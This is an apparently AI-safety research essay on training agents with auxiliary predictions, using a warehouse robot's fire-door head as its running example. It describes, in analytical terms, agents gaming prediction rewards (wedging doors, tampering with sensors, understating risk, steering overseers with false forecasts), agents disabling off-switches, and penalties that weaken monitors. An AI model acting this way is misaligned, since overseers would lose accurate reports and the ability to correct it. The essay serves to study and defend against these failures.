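In one ALFWorld example, the agent has to heat a cup and put it in a cabinet. The next observation only confirms that the cup is hot. The agent-authored target explains that the microwave works while closed and that the cup stays in the agent's hand, so the agent can go straight to the cabinet.

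After this stage, the agents imitated 32 recordings of successful attempts and then trained by reinforcement learning on the tasks. The table gives their final success rates, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and environment | No extra target (%) | Next observation (%) | Agent-authored target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 74.0 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 59.4 | 67.2 | 73.4 |
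| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 84.6 | 86.7 | 90.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 70.6 | 73.2 | 76.6 |

More training text doesn't explain the advantage of agent-authored targets, which used 46% fewer target tokens (pieces of words) than next-observation prediction in ALFWorld and 71% fewer in WebShop, a simulated online shop where agents search for and buy products. In tests before reinforcement learning, they also did better when both methods used the same number of target tokens. Preparing the targets took a lot of computation, though. For ALFWorld, the language models had to read about 48 million tokens and write about 4 million.

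The effect of next-observation prediction on capability depended heavily on whether an imitation stage followed it. Without that stage, the smaller model's final success rate in ALFWorld was 71.6% with no extra target, 70.6% with agent-authored targets, and 13.2% with next-observation prediction. One plausible reason for the drop is that learning to write the environment's replies made the model bad at writing actions, which the 32 recordings in the imitation stage were enough to repair. With imitation, next-observation prediction raised success by 3 points, so a designer who tested only that version would miss the 58-point loss.

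*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* also reports several controls. Before reinforcement learning, success in ALFWorld fell from 24.7% to 18.0% when the agent didn't write its own beliefs and questions, and to 19.3% without the search for evidence. These drops suggest that the content of the targets matters. But none of the controls paired situations with paragraphs written for other situations, so some of the gain could still come from the training itself.

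The paragraphs weren't always correct either. Three language-model judges, voting by majority, found that the evidence supported the claims in 80% of the cases they checked, and human judges found the same in 70% of a smaller sample. That error rate may be tolerable when the aim is a higher score, but it is too high for an overseer who wants to rely on the answers.

This method requires the agent's questions to be about something that could change its next action, so it would leave out the state of the fire door, which never does. Training on reward already gives the agent some incentive to learn facts that improve its decisions, but none to learn about pure side effects, so the targets that help performance most may be the ones overseers need least. UNREAL and KataGo gained from targets closely connected to doing well at their tasks, so their gains are weak evidence about how predicting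 the door's state would affect performance.

A door target might still reduce capability very little, since the door's state is a single bit and a large trunk may have plenty of room for it. But neither of these 2026 papers measured how capability changes when overseers choose a target for a fact that has no effect on reward, and neither did the studies of UNREAL, KataGo and gradient conflict. Lin and colleagues came closest. Their agents scored about as well as standard agents while basing every decision on signals that people had named, but those signals had to cover what the reward depended on. The designers would therefore have to measure the effect of the fire door target themselves.

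### Measuring the cost for the fire door

The comparison needs robots that differ only in their door target:

1. Train a robot without a door target. If the target adds 5% to the computation, give this robot 5% more training, and also compare the two after the same number of deliveries.
2. Train a robot with the true door labels at several loss weights, for example 0.1, 1 and 10.
3. Train a control robot at the same weights, with each door label taken from a different pass. The share of open doors stays at 1%, but the labels no longer match what the robot saw.
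4. Train another control to predict something visible but useless that is about as rare, such as whether a particular lamp is lit. Nothing in the robot's inputs predicts the mismatched door labels, so that head will soon output 1% every time and take up little capacity. The lamp takes up capacity much as the door does.
5. Tune the learning rate equally carefully for every robot. Xin and colleagues simulated searches over only three learning rates, and the results varied 6 to 7 times as much with the choice of rates as with the random seed. Rerunning a badly tuned robot with new seeds won't reveal this error.
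6. Repeat each version with several seeds, and record both the parcels delivered on time and the door errors on passes where the door stayed open.

Suppose the sweep gave these invented results, with false alarms below 0.1% throughout:

| Door target | Parcels on time (%) | Open doors caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | – |
| Mismatched labels, weight 1 | 95.6 | 0 |
| True labels, weight 0.1 | 95.5 | 40 |
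| True labels, weight 1 | 95.2 | 91 |
| True labels, weight 10 | 92.0 | 96 |

If the overseer needs to catch 90% of open doors, a weight of 1 is the lowest that works. At that weight, the robot's on-time delivery rate is 0.2 points higher than without a target, so the operator loses nothing by adding one. But compared with the mismatched control, learning about the door lowers the rate by 0.4 points. The designers therefore shouldn't credit the door information with the improvement, and they might find a way to teach the robot about the door that lowers the rate less. Catching another 5% of open doors lowers the rate by a further 3.2 points, which the operator may well refuse to accept.

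Differences this small take a lot of data to confirm. For 0.4 points to equal two standard errors, each robot has to deliver about 22,000 parcels, assuming late parcels are independent of one another. Variation between training runs increases the amount of data needed.

If the true labels do reduce deliveries, the designers can look for the cause by repeating the comparison with a larger trunk. If the drop in deliveries shrinks, limited capacity was probably responsible. They can also record the cosine between the two gradients during training, averaged over many steps to reduce noise. A clearly negative average would suggest that the gradients conflict, in which case lowering the weight on the door target may be enough to fix the problem. If the lamp target reduces deliveries as much as the door target does, the drop probably comes from adding any extra target.

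## How an agent can game its own predictions

Training a robot to predict whether a door is open can change what the robot tries to do as well as what it represents. If the robot gains from accurate predictions, it can improve them by learning more about the door or by making the door easier to predict. In the worst case, it keeps a fire door open all the time so that its reports to the overseer are always correct.

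### When accuracy enters the reward

An auxiliary loss doesn't create this incentive directly, because training takes the recorded state of the door as given and never compares the prediction error with what it would have been on another route.

That changes if the designers subtract the prediction error $\ell$, with a weight $\beta$, from the delivery reward $R$. For a single choice of action $a$, the gradient that training follows is then

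$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[R-\beta\ell_\theta\big]=\mathbb E\big[(R-\beta\ell_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the robot takes action $a$. The last term improves the predictions, just as an auxiliary loss does. The term before it makes an action more probable when a high total follows, and the total now includes accuracy. So training favours actions whose results the robot can predict.

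Suppose the robot can take two routes. Route A earns 10 points and leaves the door open half the time, at random. The best possible prediction is 50%, which has a log loss of $-\ln 0.5\approx0.693$. Route B earns 9.9 points and always leaves the door open, so the robot can predict the outcome with no loss.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery reward | 10 | 9.9 |
| Chance that the door stays open | 50% | 100% |
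| Lowest possible log loss | 0.693 | 0 |
| Total with accuracy weight 0.1 | 9.931 | 9.9 |
| Total with accuracy weight 0.2 | 9.861 | 9.9 |

The robot prefers B once the weight exceeds $0.1/0.693\approx0.144$. Its reports are honest, so an overseer who reads them will learn that the door is always open. But someone who monitors only their accuracy will count the change as progress.

A third route that always leaves the door shut would also have no prediction loss. If it earned 9.8 points because the robot had to wait for the door to close, the robot would still choose B. The prediction loss is the same whether the door is reliably safe or reliably dangerous, so the robot picks whichever route earns more points.

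Changing the measure of error only moves the threshold. With squared error, the unavoidable loss on route A is 0.25, and the robot switches at a weight of 0.4.

The incentive is weaker for a door that sticks on 1% of passes, because the unavoidable log loss is only 0.056. With an accuracy weight of 0.2, the robot gains about 0.011 points per pass by wedging the door open. If stopping to place the wedge makes one parcel late, the robot needs 90 passes to make up the lost points.

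Keeping the error out of the reward removes the direct incentive, but some indirect ones remain. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model may learn to search over possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data may also generalise badly once it can influence the events it predicts.

### WMLLM and its predictable molecules

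Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, built an agent whose reward does include accuracy. Its main task is to design molecules with several desirable properties. The agent, based on the language model Qwen3-8B, sees a few earlier molecules, proposes a new one and predicts its properties. An evaluator program then returns the actual values and an overall score. The reward for one proposal is

$$r=0.8\,s+0.2\,(1-D)$$

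where $s$ is the overall score and $D$ measures the error of the prediction. The agent can make several proposals in one attempt, and the attempt earns the highest $r$ among them.

This formula can favour predictable molecules over better ones. The agent increases its reward by switching to a lower-scoring molecule whenever the score falls by less than a quarter of the drop in error. For example, a molecule with a score of 0.80 and an error of 0.30 gets a reward of 0.780, while a worse molecule with a score of 0.76 and an error of 0.10 gets 0.788. These invented numbers assume that both score and error run from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues describe the score as normalised but report results above 4, so the actual threshold depends on how they scaled it.

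Training also compares the rewards of eight attempts at the same prompt and divides the differences by their spread. If all eight attempts are rewarded for molecules with the same score, training reinforces attempts based only on their prediction error. Prediction error can therefore have a large influence even with a weight of 0.2.

The evaluator presumably returns the same values each time for the same molecule, so route A's unavoidable randomness is absent here. Prediction errors come only from gaps in what the model has learned, which favours proposing molecules similar to those it already predicts well. The most predictable proposal would be a molecule the evaluator has already scored, but the agent's instructions forbid submitting the same molecule twice.

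Li and colleagues don't discuss whether the agent chose molecules that were easier to predict, and they report no version that writes predictions and trains by reinforcement learning without a reward for accuracy. They interpret the fall in prediction error during the search as a sign that the agent's model of the evaluator improved, but easier proposals could also have lowered the error. Testing the agent on a fixed set of molecules throughout training would separate the two explanations.

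The search limits the damage because it keeps molecules based on their properties and scores, regardless of how well the agent predicted them. The full system also found the best molecules in the main comparison, with an average top score of 4.385, compared with 4.214 for the best competing method. Its molecules were about as diverse as those of an agent that made no predictions (0.476 against 0.479), although the full system's diversity varied a lot between runs.

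The results also give little reason to reward accurate predictions. An agent with tools but no predictions scored 4.071. Asking it to write a prediction before each evaluation raised the score to 4.329 without further training. Reinforcement learning that included the accuracy reward added only 0.056, less than the standard deviation between runs. So about four fifths of the total gain came from asking the agent to make predictions.

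### Rewarding predictions without rewarding actions

Designers can avoid the problem by scoring only predictions about actions already taken. Reinforcement world model learning does this when it compares several predictions about the same recorded action. The same approach would work for WMLLM if its designers fixed a molecule, sampled eight predictions of its properties and rewarded the best ones. All eight would be scored against the same outcome, so none could score higher because its molecule was easier to predict.

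However, the recordings have to cover the robot's current behaviour. If the robot has since found a new route, it can't learn about the door on that route from old recordings. The designers can record new passes with the current policy, as long as they still reward only the predictions and not the choice of route.

If accuracy has to stay in the reward, the designers can try to subtract the part of the error that no predictor could avoid. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the true distribution. For the fire door, the designers could run the same pass twice in a simulator, with independent randomness. If the robot predicts $\hat y$ and the outcomes are $y_1$ and $y_2$, each 1 for open and 0 for shut, then

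$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat y-y_1)(\hat y-y_2)\big]=(\hat y-p)^2$$

where $p$ is the true probability that the door stays open. An honest 50% on route A now costs nothing on average, and neither does an honest 100% on route B. The robot therefore goes back to route A for the extra 0.1 points.

A single pass isn't enough, because the right-hand side contains $p^2$, which one yes-or-no outcome can't estimate without bias. A robot in a real warehouse rarely gets two passes under identical conditions. The correction also accounts only for randomness, so it doesn't remove the loss from mistaken beliefs. A robot that wrongly believes the door sticks on 70% of passes along route A still loses 0.04 there, so it has some reason to avoid that route until it learns the true rate.

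### Reports that change what happens

Even if the robot can't choose its route, its report can affect the door through the people who read it. Suppose workers use the fire door as a shortcut more often when they hear that it is probably open, and then leave it open behind them. If the robot reports a probability $p$, the door is open at the end of the shift with probability

$$f(p)=0.24+0.2\,p$$

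An honest report has to be correct after people react to it, so it must satisfy $p=f(p)$. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a report a fixed point in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The only fixed point here is 30%.

A *proper scoring rule*, such as log loss or squared error, gives an honest forecast the best expected score as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. If it can, a dishonest forecast may score better. With squared error, the honest forecast of 30% has an expected loss of 0.210. If the robot forecasts 23.3% instead, fewer workers use the shortcut, the actual probability falls to 28.7%, and the expected loss is 0.207. Understating the risk lowers the robot's expected loss because it makes the outcome a little more certain.

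Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only honesty is optimal in the ordinary case) fails in this way for some reactions. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring report is almost never honest unless it puts some probability at exactly 0 or 1. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring report was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

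For yes-or-no questions, designers can choose a scoring rule that makes the best report as close to honest as they like, if they know a limit on how strongly reports affect outcomes. But the penalty for the same small misreport then varies greatly with the probability. In the warehouse example, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct for an error of at most 0.01 penalizes it about 11 times as heavily near two thirds as near one half, and for an error of at most 0.005, about 111 times as heavily. They prove that any rule with such a guarantee has a similar problem. With three outcomes, such as a door that is open, latched or resting against its frame, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses a model that includes audits to construct a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation.

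Honesty isn't always enough either, because several different predictions may be self-fulfilling. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Log loss and squared error both score 10% and 90% equally, though a 90% chance of a run is much worse for the bank's customers.

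Ordinary training on recorded outcomes gives the predictor no incentive to distort its report, because the outcomes stay fixed while the predictions improve. The designers then collect new outcomes and train again. In the warehouse, a robot that starts at 23.3% moves to 28.7%, then 29.7%, and approaches 30%. With the bank, the same procedure ends at 10% if the first forecast is 55% and at 90% if it is 65%. The predictor doesn't steer towards either result, but the first forecast determines which one it reaches, whether or not that one is better.

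### Hiding some reports from their readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the readers' influence from the label. Their *counterfactual oracle* is a question-answering system that earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. In a small, random share of episodes, which they call erasures, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. In all other episodes the oracle earns nothing, and people see its answer after it has shut down. The reward is

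$$R'=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, $S$ is a proper scoring rule, $F$ is the quantity in question and $o$ is the answer. Since no one reads $o$ in the episodes that count, it can't raise its own score by influencing readers.

The answers predict what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was made public, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero in episodes where its prediction was erased, but not in those where it was public.

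For the fire door, this is mostly an advantage. The overseer wants to know whether the door will stay open if no one intervenes, so that a porter can shut it. If a correct warning leads a porter to shut the door, the designers shouldn't count the prediction as an error.

The method provides fewer labels and reduces safety somewhat. If the warehouse hides the report on 5% of shifts and the door ends up open on 12% of those, collecting 20 examples of open doors takes about 3,300 shifts. On the hidden shifts, the robot may detect an open fire door, but no one receives the warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the hypothetical world that the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the oracle needs an accurate model of what would happen if they didn't.

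Other systems can also undo the separation. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that people must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world influenced by the second's answer. Two robots that watch the same door should therefore have their reports hidden on the same shifts. The oracle must also optimize only its score on the current question, which a commenter in *problems with counterfactual oracles* notes may be hard to ensure.

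None of this affects the choice between routes A and B. The robot can leave the door open on a hidden shift as easily as on any other, and it would still predict the result perfectly.

The same limit applies to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, which proposes that an agent should plan as if its choices had no effect on other agents' decisions. The proposal is partly a response to planners that would alter the process they are supposed to imitate to make it easier to predict. A robot that planned this way would see no benefit in misleading porters, but it could still wedge a door, because a door isn't an agent. The rule also makes the robot less capable, since it would see no point in asking a person to open a door. And the rule works only if the robot's model correctly marks which parts of the world are agents.

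### Forecasts for each possible response

Sometimes no unconditional forecast can be right because the outcome depends on the forecast. Suppose a porter visits and shuts the door whenever the robot puts the chance of an open door above 50%, and otherwise the door stays open. Boeken and colleagues use a similar example about epidemics and recommend *conditional forecasts*. The robot could report that the door will be open if nobody comes and shut if the porter visits, which is correct whatever the porter does.

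This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it conditions on. If the porter also told the workers about the forecast and they changed their habits, the robot would have to condition on that too.

Conditional forecasts create another incentive, because the robot can influence which option people choose. Hudson explains this with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. Adapted to the warehouse, the example has an overseer choosing between two door closers. The door will be shut at the end of 50% of shifts with closer 1 and 25% with closer 2. If the robot reports both figures honestly, the overseer picks closer 1, and the robot's expected log score is $-0.693$. If it reports closer 2 honestly but claims that closer 1 would work on 20% of shifts, the overseer picks closer 2, and the expected score rises to $-0.562$. No one tests the false forecast,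 because closer 1 is never used.

Hudson's remedy is to have two or more predictors compete. With two, each earns its own score minus the other's:

$$S_1=s(p_1)-s(p_2),\qquad S_2=s(p_2)-s(p_1)$$

The two predictors' totals always sum to zero, so neither gains by steering the overseer towards a more predictable option, which helps both equally. Suppose the overseer uses the more favourable forecast for each closer. If one predictor claims 20% for closer 1 and the other honestly reports 50%, the overseer still chooses closer 1, and the dishonest predictor's expected score is $-0.223$. If both claim 20%, either can gain 0.223 by honestly reporting 50% instead.

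Hudson proves that when every predictor knows the true probabilities, in every equilibrium the overseer chooses the best option and receives an honest forecast for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Forecasts for the rejected options have weaker guarantees, unless the overseer sometimes chooses at random among acceptable options.

The experiments used an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson deliberately encouraged manipulation by training predictors with a gradient that ran through their influence on the decision. Without competition, accuracy across all the actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. In a second experiment, training a manipulative predictor against a slightly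 different version of itself removed the manipulation faster and more completely than blocking the gradient through the decision.

Zero-sum scoring could also remove the preference for route B. Two door heads with the same information both have a loss of 0.693 on route A, so the difference between their losses is zero on both routes. But if one head has more information about the door on route A, and its score affects the robot's choice of route, it scores better by steering the robot to route A, where the other head predicts poorly. Hudson leaves the theory of predictors with different information for later work.

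### Interfering with the labels

A robot that earns a reward for accuracy can also leave the door alone and change what the sensor records. If it parks a pallet against the sensor's switch, it can predict "shut" every time with no loss. Unlike the reports on route B, which were true, these are false whenever the door sticks open.

Human records have the same weakness. Suppose workers notice and log half of the scrapes on the front of a shelf and none on the back. The agent can't predict whether a scrape on the front will be logged, so even its best prediction has a log loss of 0.693, but it can reliably predict that a scrape on the back won't be. Rewarding the agent for predicting the damage log therefore favours damage that workers won't notice.

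Hiding reports doesn't prevent this. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the automatic system that scores the answers can't be manipulated, and the oracle's incentives are safe only if this is true. Some tasks nearly meet this condition. In one of WMLLM's additional tasks, the agent proposes a set of integers, and the evaluator checks the set and calculates the score from scratch, so a false claim about the score doesn't help the agent. In a warehouse, however, no program can calculate whether a door is open without a sensor or a person.

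Random inspections can expose the interference, but they hardly change the incentive. Suppose someone checks 5% of passes and corrects the label when the sensor is wrong. With the switch held closed and the door sticking on 1% of passes, only 0.05% of the final labels are "open". The unavoidable loss drops from 0.056 to about 0.004, so the robot still gains 92% of what it would have gained without inspections. To remove the incentive, the designers would need to put the sensor out of the robot's reach or stop rewarding accuracy.

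### Choosing robots by their predictions

Even if the designers keep accuracy out of every robot's reward, they can bring the incentive back by selecting robots for accuracy. Suppose they train 20 robots, each in its own warehouse, and copy the ones with the lowest prediction error. If one robot has learned by accident to wedge its door open, it will have a nearly perfect record, and the designers will copy the habit along with the weights.

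Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner could gain by doing something but its training doesn't lead it to do so. Their outer loop was *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate.

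In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random targets that each average zero, so the right prediction for both is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one target adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it stops the other target from varying at the next step, which makes that target easier to predict. Learners almost never found this trick under ordinary training but often did under population-based training, especially in large populations with short intervals between selections.

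In another test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The agents were trained only to maximize immediate reward, so they should have defected every time. Agents trained with a basic algorithm nearly always did, but population-based training again often produced cooperation. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it shows that selection had led the agents to give up immediate reward for later reward, which their own training gave them no reason to do.

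This happened even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also acts on a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in a good position. Similarly, a robot that habitually wedges doors tends to arrive at doors that are already wedged. Q-learning, a common algorithm, sometimes failed for this reason without any outer loop, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

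The third experiment simulated a news recommender that predicts which article a user will click. Recommendations changed what users liked and which users stayed. In 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster. Above 60% accuracy, it changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. These feedback effects were built into the simulation, so it shows how selection can exploit them but doesn't measure how strong they are on real platforms.

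Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its surroundings more predictable, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in the first two tests, although agents in some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method didn't work well in the recommender.

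The designers could score every candidate door robot on the same recorded passes, made by a robot that isn't in the competition, so that a candidate gains nothing by wedging its own door. They should also do this when they compare different loss weights, because picking the best robot from a sweep is a form of selection too. They still need to watch what each robot does to its own door, since a robot can predict the recordings well and still leave doors open in use. Warehouse operators can recreate the problem if they buy whichever robot has the best record of door reports in daily use, because the market will then favour robots that make their doors predictable.

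## Using the predictions to penalise or block actions

If an overseer reads that the robot will probably leave the fire door open, they will want to prevent it. Let $\hat d(s,a)$ be the predicted probability that the door stays open if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The designers can use this number in three ways.

| Use | How the robot chooses its action |
|---|---|
| Report | It maximises deliveries, and a person reads $\hat d$ |
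| Block | It maximises deliveries among the actions with $\hat d\le\tau$ |
| Penalise | It maximises deliveries minus $\lambda\hat d$ |

Suppose the operator considers an open door as bad as five late parcels, so $\lambda=5$. If waiting for the door to shut makes 0.1 more parcels late, the wait is worthwhile whenever the chance of an open door exceeds $0.1/5=2\%$. A threshold of 2% then gives the same decision as the penalty. When more parcels are at stake, the two rules can lead to different decisions. If a route gains 0.6 parcels but has a 10% chance of an open door, a penalised robot takes it because the penalty is only 0.5, while a robot with the threshold does not.

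### How each use affects the prediction

Suppose the robot leaves the door open on 20% of passes whichever of ten routes it takes, and the head's predictions for the routes have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the robot picks a route for its speed and uses the prediction only for reporting, the reported figure averages 20%. If it picks the route with the lowest prediction, the reported figure averages 12.3%, but the robot still leaves the door open on 20% of passes. Choosing the lowest prediction favours routes whose risk the head underestimates, so the reported figure is too low even though nobody trained the robot to mislead.

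A threshold of 15% should block all ten routes, but if the robot can propose another route after each refusal, at least one gets through in 82% of cases.

Blocking also removes labels, because when the robot doesn't make a pass, nobody finds out whether the door would have stayed open. False alarms therefore go uncorrected. The designers could allow a small random share of passes that would otherwise be blocked, with a porter standing by. This is reasonable for predictions about the door, but not when the robot is predicted to collide with a person.

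When the reward includes a penalty for predicted harm, the robot gets more reward wherever the head underestimates the risk, and training makes the actions that lead there more frequent. Penalties select for these errors more strongly than other uses of the prediction do, because training repeats the selection over millions of steps. A reward for accuracy differs in that it contains the prediction error rather than the predicted harm.

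### Attainable utility preservation

Researchers have tested a penalty built from learned auxiliary predictions, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an agent for changing what it could still achieve. The designers supply a set $\mathcal R$ of auxiliary rewards, and the agent learns a function $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ for each one. This function estimates how much of $R_i$ the agent could collect if it took action $a$ and then pursued only $R_i$. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

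$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the warehouse robot can shove the fire door, which guarantees an on-time parcel but jams the door open, or push it gently, which gets the parcel there on time in 90% of cases. With three auxiliary goals, invented values and the paper's default weight of 0.67, one step looks like this:

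| | Do nothing | Shove | Push gently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the fire door shut | 8 | 2 | 7.8 |
| Reaching the charger | 5 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Tidying the shelves | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Penalty (0.67 × change / 20) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Expected parcels on time | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The penalty makes the gentle push the better choice. It also penalises the robot for getting closer to the charger, even though this is harmless. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply in that case.

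The tests of AUP used five small grid worlds. Each had one possible side effect that didn't reduce the agent's reward, such as pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. An ordinary agent caused the side effect in three of the five worlds. An AUP agent with a perfect model of the world, planning nine steps ahead, avoided it in all five. The auxiliary rewards were random functions of the state, so the designers didn't need to know which side effects to look for. The agent used 30 of these rewards by default, although five were enough.

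A version without the world model still disabled the off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is one point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and doing nothing for one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on or shuts down. The planning agent avoided this mistake by comparing the results of several steps of inaction.

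Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Its reward ignores green patterns, which it can easily destroy on the way, much as the robot's reward ignores the fire door. Training had three stages:

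1. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and an encoder learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
2. A separate network spent a million steps learning the $Q$ function for this reward.
3. The researchers froze that network and trained the agent with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The third task used a longer schedule, and the fourth included earlier practice on the first task.

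| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The researchers got their best result on the task they had used to tune their settings, and they tested the agents in the same environments they had trained them in. Agents given a cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the fourth task, where cells change on their own, they usually earned no reward.

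The weight $\lambda$ also needs to be chosen carefully. In the first task, a final $\lambda$ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a later version that accepts arbitrary scoring functions in place of $Q$ values and adjusts $\lambda$ during use, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

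AUP can reduce damage without showing the overseer what the damage would have been. In SafeLife, a large penalty means the action would make one number, computed from a compressed image, easier or harder to raise. A door head protects against fewer kinds of damage, but an overseer can understand its output.

### Future tasks, and effects that the agent undoes

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason to care about side effects, which is that someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. They add a reward for keeping later tasks possible:

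$$r_{\text{aux}}=\beta D\sum_iF(i)\,\mathbb E\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach goal $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to reach that goal from the current state $s$. The baseline $s'$ is the state the world would be in if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. The weight $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks, and $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that.

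For example, with $\gamma=0.95$, a goal three steps away in the default world has a value of $0.95^3\approx0.86$. If the robot's actions leave the goal eight steps away, the value falls to $0.95^8\approx0.66$. If they bring it within two steps, the value stays at 0.86, so the robot gains nothing by improving on the default.

Without that limit, agents interfered with other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because once the sushi was eaten, the agent could no longer do future tasks that involved it. When the formula included the default policy, an exact implementation left the dish alone and caused no side effects in the three other environments where it ran. A learned approximation was less reliable, interfering 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 without the default policy. In the hardest puzzle, it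 caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an ordinary agent. Krakovna and colleagues' proof that the method gives no incentive to interfere covers only worlds without randomness.

One of their examples closely resembles the fire door. An agent leaves a house to go to the shop, and if it doesn't shut the front door, the wind will knock over a vase. AUP compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. With enough lookahead, it penalises the agent for the vase when the door opens. Once the agent is outside, though, the vase will break if it does nothing. The agent has already been penalised, so it has no reason to go back and shut the door. Comparing with doing nothing from the start does give it a reason, because the vase would then have stayed intact.

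But that comparison can also make an agent undo its own work. Suppose the robot earns its point when a parcel reaches the loading bay. If it had done nothing, the parcel would still be on the shelf, so after earning the point, the robot can reduce its measured impact by carrying the parcel back. Turner and colleagues chose the step-by-step comparison to prevent this. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the task reward should deal with it by giving reward in every state where the task is complete, so that the robot would earn points for each minute the parcel spends in the bay.

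*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections to that reply. A reward large enough to stop the robot from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects that come with the finished state. Some tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns reward bit by bit. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper concludes that the problem is unsolved and needs a new baseline.

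They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the agent is driving a car on a motorway. In the warehouse, a robot that stops in the doorway holds the fire door open. Where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, almost everything an agent does leads to a different outcome from doing nothing. An agent that predicts those consequences well faces a large penalty for every action and may not act at all.

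Penalising the agent based on the door head's prediction avoids much of this dispute, because the agent can leave a parcel in the bay without penalty, but it protects only the door.

### Why training against a prediction weakens it as evidence

Suppose the door head catches 90% of open doors and raises about 100 alarms in 10,000 passes, 10 of them false. The designers then train the robot with a penalty on the head's output, and the number of alarms falls to 28. Two quite different robots would produce that figure:

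| After training with the penalty | Open doors | Share caught | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves fewer doors open | 20 | 90% | 18 | 10 |
| The head misses more open doors | 100 | 18% | 18 | 10 |

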